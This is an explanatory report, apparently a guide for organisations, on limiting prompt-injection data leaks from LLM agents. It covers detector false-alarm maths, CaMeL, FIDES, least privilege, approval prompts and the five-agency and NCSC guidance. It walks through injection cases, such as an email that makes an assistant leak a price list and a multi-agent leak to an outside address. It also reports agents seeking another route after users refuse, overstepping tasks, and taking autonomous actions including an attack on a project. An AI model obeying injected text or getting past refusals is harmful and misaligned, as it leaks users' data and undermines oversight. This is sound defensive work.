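pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are this rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching all 10 attacks instead of 9 would barely change that share, but cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about 8%.

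The same detector would work well where attacks are common. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés. Over 90% of these injections contained only material such as lists of skills, with no explicit instruction. At a 1% attack rate, about 90% of the detector's alerts would be real. Job applicants have an obvious reason to hide such text, though, so the 1% rate is a poor guide to how many emails are attempts to steal data.

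A company can improve the result by combining signals or watching fewer actions. In the table, any second detector is assumed to be as accurate as the first.

| Arrangement | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all actions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Alert if either of two detectors fires | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Alert only if both fire, with independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
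| Alert only if both fire, but the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| One detector on the 10,000 riskiest actions, which include 9 of the 10 attacks | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

Requiring two alarms helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Two text classifiers with similar training data will probably be wrong about the same emails, while a text classifier and an egress alert are less likely to be. The last arrangement needs only one detector, but the company has to know which actions are risky. For the email assistant, these might be messages and web requests to new destinations after it has opened a private file. On an average day, both approaches miss an attack that the single detector would have caught.

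### Blocking an action or speeding the response

The share of alerts that are real matters most when a person has to read each one. If auto mode wrongly blocks a tool call, Claude Code receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so the mistake leads to little more than a retry. In the version described in the first of Anthropic's two articles, auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to step in. A company can therefore tolerate many more false alarms from an automatic block than from a system that sends every alert to an analyst.

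Automatic checks still take computing time. Kale and Vishwanath calculated that, at the default threshold, an ordinary probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to a slower second check, while their retrained probe would send 74,000. If each of these slower checks took one second, they would take about 88 hours with the ordinary probe and 21 hours with the retrained one.

To prevent a leak, the system has to hold an action until the detector has checked it. Zavrak's detector examines a session only after it ends, so it can help an investigation but can't stop the web request that sends the data out. A canary login also often triggers an alert only after the leak, when the thief tries to use it.

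A late alert is more useful for some kinds of data than others. If a password is stolen, the company can change it before the thief does much damage. It can't take back a price list that a competitor has read, but it can still remove the malicious email from other employees' inboxes before their AI assistants retrieve it.

Some systems only warn the agent. Claude Code's probe for incoming text adds a note that the content looks suspicious, then passes it on. This avoids stopping a task over a false alarm, but it relies on the model the attacker is trying to mislead to act on the warning. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks, so a company also needs limits that work when detection fails.

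### Judging a supplier's accuracy figure

A supplier's claim that a detector is 99% accurate doesn't show that it can catch leaks. In the example with a million actions, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate and catch nothing. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and for the number of alerts the detector would produce each day on the buyer's own agents.

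Familiar test data can greatly inflate a detector's score, as PIGuard's result on BIPIA shows. Zavrak measured a similar effect: the detector that ignored content had an AUROC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.64 when the test tasks were new. A test should therefore use new tasks and include harmless text that resembles an attack, such as an email asking a colleague to forward a file.

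Even the count of successful attacks can be wrong. Shaw examined an existing test and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent. The test also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's task. This gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, when the true rate on the same recorded runs was 1.2%. A supplier that used such a test could claim to have stopped attacks that never reached the agent, so a buyer should ask to see some of the individual runs.

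Defences that score well on fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt. Buyers should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the detector worked and could revise their attacks after each failure. David C advises particular caution about any product whose supplier claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

A trial on the buyer's own agents is more informative than any published figure. The supplier can fix the threshold in advance and run the detector for a few weeks without blocking anything, while the buyer counts the false alarms. The buyer can then send harmless test injections through the mailbox to see how many the detector catches. If it catches 300 out of 300 varied tests, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%.

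## Which controls limit a leak when detection fails?

A company can limit a leak without recognising the attack by removing or weakening one of the conditions for it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content or a way to send data out. Most controls that do this are ordinary code outside the model, so they work even on a malicious email that no detector would recognise. They also stop the agent doing some useful work, and several research teams have measured how much.

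### Less private data

Developers often give agents broad keys and service accounts because, as RK notes, that is the quickest way to get a demo working. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Suppose the employee who asks about deliveries can open every sales file, but the question concerns only one folder of supplier contracts. If the program limits the run to that folder, the injected search for the price list finds nothing. The program has to choose the folder from the employee's request before any outside text enters the context window. If the model chooses it after reading the mail, the competitor's paragraph can influence the choice.

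Restrictions that fit the work badly reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a tool filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs at the start and the program removes the rest. It used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. With the filter, none of 576 attacks succeeded, compared with 4.3% without it, but the share of completed tasks fell from 86.6% to 25.0%.

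Studies of Progent, which checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy, differ widely on how many tasks agents can still complete. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it for agents that run computer commands and found that it cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models. In the AgentDojo tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent with Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, the same number as with the paper's own defence. A company therefore needs to test a policy on its own agents' work before relying on either figure.

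Short-lived credentials, which expire minutes after the program issues them, limit how long a thief can use stolen keys. The thief who stole Amazon keys from a model provider tried some of them within hours, and a key that lasted 15 minutes would probably have expired by then. But short-lived credentials would not stop the price-list leak, because the assistant is allowed to use them throughout the run.

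A company can also divide private data between agents. The extended email assistant has five private data sources, four untrusted inputs and three outward channels, which give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible leak paths. Suppose one agent keeps the mailbox and calendar, along with all the untrusted inputs and outward channels. It has 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 paths. A second agent gets the shared files, customer database and staff chat, but only one untrusted input and one outward channel, so it has 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The total falls to 27, provided the two agents never exchange text. But neither agent can then compare a supplier's email with the contract.

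### Less untrusted content

The company could let the assistant read mail only from addresses that staff have written to before. This would have blocked the competitor's email, which came from a new sender. It would also block first enquiries from customers, and it would fail if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox.

Isolated reading lets an agent use outside text without giving that text control of its tools. In 2023, Willison proposed a version called the Dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text, and a privileged model uses the tools without ever reading that text. The privileged model receives only a label, such as "email summary 1", and can have the program display the content it stands for.

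This stops a stranger's email from adding a search for the price list, but the email can still change the quarantined model's answer. If the task is to find a contact's address and send a document there, an instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

Other designs also trade flexibility for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The paper's design patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

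### Fewer ways out

An allowlist of approved destinations blocked every leak in the Silent Egress experiment, but data can still leave through an approved destination. In EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft domain forwarded the request to the attacker's server. A similar leak can happen without a software flaw if the list approves an entire file-sharing service where both the company and a competitor have accounts. The assistant can then upload the price list to the competitor's folder. A better rule approves only the company's own account, or a particular page or recipient.

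The chat window should also not load images or link previews automatically, since either can send data before the employee does anything. A company could go further and let the assistant open only addresses that appear word for word in its source material, so the model can't add prices to them.

Even then, an attacker could supply many addresses and learn something from which one the assistant opens. If there are N addresses and the assistant opens r of them in order, its choices reveal at most

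r × log₂N

bits of information. With 1,000 addresses, each choice reveals about 10 bits. The 1.9 kilobytes of prices in the earlier leak are about 15,200 bits, so they would need some 1,500 requests. A limit of five requests per run would prevent that, but 50 bits is still enough to reveal a PIN or whether a contract has been signed.

Limits on the size and number of messages work the same way. They protect a customer database far better than they protect a password, which is short enough to fit in one message.

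Companies also need to test that these restrictions work. *The Same Zero* describes a check of email recipients against an approved list. The check never took effect on the email tools, but because it also caused no false blocks, normal use didn't reveal the fault. Sending a harmless message to an unapproved test address would have exposed it.

### How CaMeL works

In 2025, a research team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that adds controls on data to the Dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025) explains its main steps in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to send the delivery clause of a contract to the contact named in the supplier's last email.

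1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, finds the contact's address, fetches the contract, extracts the clause and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It stores the email and the contract as variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
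3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an instruction to find the price list, nothing happens, because the program has no line that does this.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels "sources" and "readers". The address came from an outsider's email, so it keeps that label when the program uses it later.
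5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the address is unknown or its owner may not read the contract, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

Step 3 stops an outsider from adding actions to the plan, and steps 4 and 5 deal with the altered address. An attacker could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong clause, and the supplier would then receive false information from a company it trusts. CaMeL's labels wouldn't prevent this because they restrict where a value can go without checking whether it is true.

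### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL blocks almost all attacks in published tests, but the share of tasks it completes depends heavily on the model and the policies. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes the original results. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of AgentDojo's four areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three areas and 1.4% in travel.

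Other teams found larger losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw*, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as SecureClaw. That paper promotes a rival system, and CaMeL had to be adapted to its test set-up, so the results may understate CaMeL's performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a rival, Randori, reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks on. Randori completed about twice as many with its checks always on, which suggests that a less restrictive design can recover some of the loss.

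Newer models lose less of their ability to complete ordinary tasks when CaMeL is applied. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested CaMeL with its data policies switched off. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed. Multi-CaMeL is the paper's extension of CaMeL. The row for Claude Fable 5 leaves out 52 tasks that the model refused, perhaps because it recognised a security test.

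| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

These losses occurred with the data policies off, so a company that turned them on would probably lose more. The improvement is also uneven. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% without CaMeL to 67.9% with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%.

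Most of the failures happened because the model had to write its plan before seeing any data. Under CaMeL, for instance, the email assistant could load a carrier's tracking page mentioned in a supplier's email only if the original program already allowed for loading such a page. With multi-CaMeL, limits on what agents could pass to each other caused further failures.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a screen. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model use, or $11.57 with an added check that the screen's contents were consistent.

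Implementing only part of CaMeL may not work. *INFUSE* took CaMeL's idea of basing a policy only on the trusted request and used it to check shell commands, but left out the separate models and the interpreter. The check barely changed the success rate of attacks. This is little evidence about the full design, but it gives buyers a reason to be cautious about products described as "CaMeL-style".

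### When agents pass text to each other

A group of agents can leak data even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One took the user's request, a second searched a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction injected into the database made the third agent also email the summary to an outside address.

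The first two agents kept to their plans, but the first pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request, including the untrusted text in the summary, as instructions from its user.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request into instructions, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

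The test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so it provides little evidence about a determined attacker. Because the data policies were off, the test also didn't measure how well labels stop an attacker from changing a recipient. The interpreter also has a known fault that can leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted value determined which branch of the program set it.

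Another successor, CaMeLoT, checks the plan against its rules before running it, which could reveal a forbidden step before the agent is halfway through the task.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also uses labels and a quarantined model, but lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each item as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. Anything derived from two items is untrusted if either of them is. If the sets R₁ and R₂ contain the people who may read each item, the people who may read the result are

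R₁ ∩ R₂

that is, only those in both sets. Suppose the sales team may read the price list, while only the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Only the employee may then read a summary of both, so the assistant can't send it to the supplier by itself.

The same rule also guards against accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant answers a colleague's question with sales figures that someone else sent its user in confidence. The labels would prevent the reply from going out automatically.

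FIDES has two main rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, a company can require both rules to be met or accept either one.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. If the model reads the variable, FIDES treats the model's context as untrusted and restricts what the model may do next. The model can also send a narrow question to a quarantined model, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer may be wrong, but it can't contain an injected instruction.

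Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column weights each area by its number of tasks.

| Share of ordinary tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 82% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 52% |

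Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent. With policies on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and found no real breaches. Many of the banking tasks the agent could no longer complete required it to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

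The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which actions an agent takes may still learn something from them, as with the prepared web addresses.

Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each design needed a person's approval. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals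 as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can approve a piece of data once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email and the agent can then do all ten. This can also make a mistake more harmful, because if the user misses a hidden paragraph in the email, approving the email lets that paragraph influence everything the agent does afterwards.

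### Use in products

Label checks are starting to appear in products. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for label checks with some tools, and GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If a mailbox connector had no label, a stranger's email would enter as trusted text, and private mail could be sent out as public data. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would be safer but would block more work until developers had labelled every tool.

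According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's agent platform instead checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language. These rules are easier to write than labels, but applying them takes judgement, so the check is probably less predictable than comparing two lists of readers.

None of these announcements includes attack or task-completion rates from customers' agents. The evidence that the designs work still comes from benchmarks.

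### When human approval works

Policies can't settle every case, so most designs leave the exceptions to a person. Approval is useful when the person has information the program lacks, such as whether a new address belongs to a supplier. Approval becomes a formality when requests are frequent or unclear.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax reports better evidence from Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command: testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they seem to read a plan more carefully than a single command, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

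People without a technical background also approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's automatic review, and the third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

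The group with standing rules did worst, with about 60% of the excessive actions going through, compared with roughly 46% under automatic review and 40% with separate approvals. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. The agent overstepped without an attacker involved, and participants risked no real data, so the rates may not carry over to a hostile request at work.

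Unclear approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the effect of the action. Such a prompt might show only the command that starts a script, not the dangerous instructions inside it.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a denial. People in Yan's separate-approvals group refused about 60% of the excessive actions. At that rate, three independent requests would give a 78% chance of at least one approval. A program can help by ending the run after a refusal or by blocking every later request that would send the same data out.

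Designers can also make approval prompts rarer and more precise. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to an exact effect, so an agent can't get permission for one action and then carry out another. All 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks succeeded, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But the approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether a busy employee would notice a wrong recipient.

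For the email assistant, a useful prompt would show that the assistant is about to send 214 prices from a confidential file to a site nobody in the company has used. RK recommends basing approval requirements on how much damage an action could do, rather than on how confident the model sounds. Under that rule, the employee would see a prompt before private data went to a new recipient, but not for every mailbox search.

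### Three sets of controls for the email assistant

The table applies three sets of controls to the extended assistant with its 60 possible leak paths.

| Controls | What can still leak | Useful tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access:** no customer database or staff chat, one file folder per task, short-lived credentials | Mail, calendar entries and the chosen folder, to any destination | Questions about customer records or past chats; searches across all files |
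| **Closed exits:** approved web pages only, email only to colleagues, no outside calendar guests, no automatic images or links | Data sent through an approved page or passed on by a colleague | Replying to customers, inviting suppliers to meetings, opening unfamiliar websites |
| **Labels and approval:** isolated reading, a check of who may read each item, a prompt for exceptions | Data with a wrong label, data an employee wrongly approves, small amounts revealed by the agent's choices | Jobs where an email decides the next step; some complex tasks that the model can't plan around the labels |

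Narrow access reduces the number of paths to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. It stops the price-list leak if the list is outside the chosen folder, but the competitor could instead ask for the week's emails and receive them at any address.

Closing exits still leaves 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 paths, because the assistant can load pages and send email. The higher count is misleading because the formula counts access to ten approved pages the same as access to the whole web. These controls would block the request to the competitor's site whatever the email contained. But if one approved page is a supplier portal where visitors can post comments, injected instructions could make the assistant post prices there for a competitor to read. The company would need to block posting or make the page read-only.

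Labels and approval leave all 60 paths open but add a check to each. They would stop the comment on the portal if the company had labelled the portal as public, but if an administrator had labelled it as internal, the prices would go out without an approval prompt. The supplier could also receive any file it is entitled to read, even if the employee had not meant to send it yet.

Blocking the routes by which this assistant can send data out is the best first step. The employee can still ask it to compare a supplier's email with the contract, and most of the tasks it can no longer complete need only one extra step from the employee, such as sending a reply the assistant has drafted. Limiting the assistant's access to data can then reduce what could leak through a route that was missed. Labels are worth adding mainly if the assistant has to write to outsiders without an employee sending each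 message.

None of the three sets protects text the assistant sends to an outside model provider. Isolated reading could help if the company ran the quarantined model on its own computers, an option Willison describes for CaMeL. The outside provider would then receive the employee's request but not the emails or the contract.

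## How should an organisation introduce agents and respond to a leak?

Before the email assistant launches, someone at the company has to decide which routes through which data could leak to block, and do the same for every other agent it runs. Government agencies and a security foundation have published advice on organising this work.

### What the six agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking a permission only once. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something nobody intended, with or without an attacker. Structural risks arise when faults spread between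 connected agents and tools, and accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action. The price-list leak involves at least three of these categories, so a company that assigns each one to a different team can't expect any single team to find the leak.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A company should first consider whether something simpler would do the job, or whether it could drop the process altogether. It should then introduce agents in phases, expanding an agent's access and independence as staff learn how it behaves, and reducing them after failures. The agencies also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

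The agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company can reverse most agent errors, for example by restoring a deleted folder or an earlier version of the agent, but it can't recall a leaked price list from a competitor. For leaks, the principle therefore favours checks before data leaves, and the agencies list network egress among the actions that may need a person's approval.

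### The UK centre's steps and OWASP's list

David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) deals more narrowly with prompt injection. It recommends that companies make developers and risk owners aware of the problem, design systems so that ordinary code limits what the model can do, make attacks harder, and monitor for them.

For the design step, David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the competitor's email, the assistant could then do only what the competitor may do, so it couldn't open the price list. But it also couldn't open the company's copy of the contract after reading a supplier's email, so most companies would need exceptions.

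The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is that organisations should name who is responsible for each agent's operation and have a way to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice followed safety tests in July in which agents took 19 autonomous actions involving real people or organisations, including a failed attack on an open-source project. A stop control is therefore useful even when no outsider has hijacked the agent.

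OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list for agents the day after David C's post. More than 100 people contributed to it, according to OWASP (2025). The names below come from the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), and the explanations draw on the slides for *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

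| OWASP risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an email or document changes what the agent is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on credentials it shouldn't have |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool or model changes the agent's behaviour |
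| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident but false explanation persuades a person to approve something |
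| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose |

OWASP lists EchoLeak under goal hijack, one of its ten risks. OWASP's announcement describes these risks as the experience of early adopters, but no customer is known to have lost data to EchoLeak.

OWASP's ten-item list has no entry for missing or misleading records, which the joint guidance treats as a separate risk. A company that used only OWASP's list could check every item and still be unable to tell afterwards what an agent had sent out. Sotiropoulos does recommend detailed logs as a protection, and advises against running any agent without monitoring.

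All three sources recommend narrow permissions, monitoring, and limits that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the NCSC co-wrote the joint guidance and took part in OWASP's consultation, and the joint guidance refers readers to OWASP.

The published advice leaves several practical questions open, such as where low risk ends, how long to keep traces and how many minutes a company may take to stop an agent. The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions, and keeping logs compact, but they don't say what to discard when these aims conflict. The advice is not binding either. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that its material is general and that the agencies accept no liability for its use. David C's advice is a blog post, and formal NCSC guidance will eventually replace the August advice.

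### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out many of the uses companies want agents for, including the email assistant, which handles sensitive material such as private mail and contracts. However, the joint guidance's conclusion is less strict and recommends starting with low-risk tasks. On that reading, a company can move on to more sensitive work once it has evidence that its controls work.

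The argument for the strict reading is that a leak is permanent, whereas a company that delays can still introduce agents later. If it waits six months, it loses the time agents would have saved in that period, but it may get a more resistant model and better controls.

The case against it is that employees may not wait. Many already use unapproved tools because approval is slow or the approved tools don't meet their needs. NCSC Ireland's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* treats adoption as settled and covers only how to do it securely. The centre's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) also calls for usage policies to cover the tools that staff already use informally.

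A rough calculation shows when refusal backfires. Let s be the share of interested employees who would use an unapproved agent if the company refused to provide one, and let r be how many times more likely an unapproved agent is to leak data than the approved one. If everyone would otherwise use the approved agent, and leaks are equally damaging, refusal causes more leaks when

s × r > 1

If 30% of employees get around the ban and their agents are four times as likely to leak as approved ones, the ban increases expected leaks by 20% (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). If their agents are only twice as likely to leak, the ban reduces expected leaks by 40%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it depends on the company's own controls. An approved agent that can send data out freely and leaves no record of its actions may be hardly safer than an unapproved one, which weakens the argument for approving it.

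An agent's task is also a poor guide to its risk. The assistant leaked the price list while summarising messages about deliveries, which sounds harmless. A company should judge the risk by what the agent can read and where it can send data. It can then quickly offer a restricted assistant, so that employees have less reason to find their own, and hold back the riskier functions until it has tested them.

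### Find the agents and give each one an owner

The company can't restrict agents it hasn't found, so it should start by searching for them. The administration pages of its business software list many of the agents people have built there, and its access management system lists the OAuth grants that connect outside tools to mail and files. EDR records can reveal agents on laptops. Staff can report the rest, especially if the company promises not to punish anyone who does so by a set date.

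The results go into a registry. The agencies recommend comparing it regularly with the agents that are running and denying access to any that aren't in it. Blocking unregistered agents on the first day would probably break work that people depend on and teach them to hide their agents better. A month's notice gives owners time to register their agents, though the company should suspend an agent at once if it is exposing something serious.

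Each entry needs a named person as owner, with a deputy. The owner knows what the agent is for, answers for its access, and can stop it. A whole team, such as sales, should not be the owner, because each member can assume that someone else is watching. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the company should reassign the agent or switch it off. DIGIT reports that the NCSC likewise wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it was granted.

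### Sort the agents by leak conditions

A company with a hundred agents can't review them all in the first week. The leak conditions give it an order.

| Leak conditions the agent meets | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The email assistant | Review first, and close its exits in the meantime |
| Private data and untrusted content, no known way out | An assistant that only displays text | Check that it can't load images, links or pages |
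| Private data and a way out, no known untrusted content | An agent that emails payroll reports to staff | Look for outside text in documents, memory and tool descriptions |
| Untrusted content and a way out, no private data | A research agent that reads public websites | Check that it has no saved logins and sends no text to other agents |
| One or none | An agent that reformats text an employee pastes in | Register it and review it when it changes |

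When sorting agents, the company should treat those that exchange text as one system, because two agents can together meet all three conditions even if neither does alone. Within the top group, the agents with the most valuable data come first.

### The launch decision for the email assistant

According to DIGIT, the NCSC's test is that if a company can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, "it is not ready for deployment". The test is useful only if the company tries to do all three, instead of asking the supplier whether they are possible. Suppose the company sets five requirements and tests the email assistant in a separate system with invented data.

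| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or deputy can stop it within ten minutes | The deputy stops it one evening without warning | Stopped in six minutes |
| It can't send data to unapproved destinations | Testers have it load a new site, email an outsider and invite an outside guest | The controls block the page and the email, but the invitation goes out |
| An analyst can reconstruct a run | A colleague plants a harmless instruction in an email, and the analyst works only from the trace | The analyst finds the email, but not the web address the assistant tried to load |
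| Administrators can remove a malicious email everywhere | They delete a test email from ten mailboxes | The assistant's search index keeps it for another day |
| The assistant is still useful | Staff try 50 typical tasks | It completes 41 |

The company shouldn't launch this version. It can switch off the calendar tool, which failed, and the web tool, whose use it can't reconstruct. Until the supplier repairs the index, the company can make the assistant search mailboxes directly. The assistant can still compare a supplier's email with a contract and send the result to a colleague. After repeating the tests, the owner could approve a six-week pilot for 20 employees who don't handle salaries or health records.

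This decision departs from the strict wording of the joint guidance because the assistant will read confidential contracts. The owner should write down why the company accepts that risk and which events would end the pilot, such as an attempt to send private data outside the company.

A pilot without incidents is weak evidence of safety, since 20 employees may not receive a single email containing a prompt injection in six weeks. The pilot can show whether the assistant saves time and how many false alarms it causes, but the company has to keep sending its own harmless test injections to learn about attacks. If those stay contained, the company can add the web tool through a proxy that records full web addresses. It should let the assistant reply to customers last, with a person approving each reply.

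### Review again when something changes

The approval applies only to the assistant as tested, so the registry should record the assistant's permissions and the versions of its model, instructions and tools. A change to any of these should trigger another review.

The size of the review can depend on the change, since people would stop reporting changes if a committee had to review every spelling correction in the instructions. A new tool, data source or source of outside text adds possible leak paths, so the owner should sort the agent again and repeat the launch tests. A new model or set of instructions adds no paths but may change how the agent responds to an attack, so rerunning the test injections automatically may be enough.

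An agent can change without the company's involvement. A weekly test can show that a supplier's new model behaves differently, even if the supplier didn't announce it. Comparing current permissions with the registry can show that an agent's access has grown. Approvals should expire, perhaps after six months, so that an agent loses its access if no one renews its approval. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends regularly reassessing how much autonomy an agent has.

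### What the supplier should do and what stays with the customer

The six agencies address their advice on designing agents mainly to developers, but their advice on deploying and operating agents to both vendors and operators. A customer and a supplier could therefore each assume that the other is doing the monitoring, so their contract should state which of them is responsible for it.

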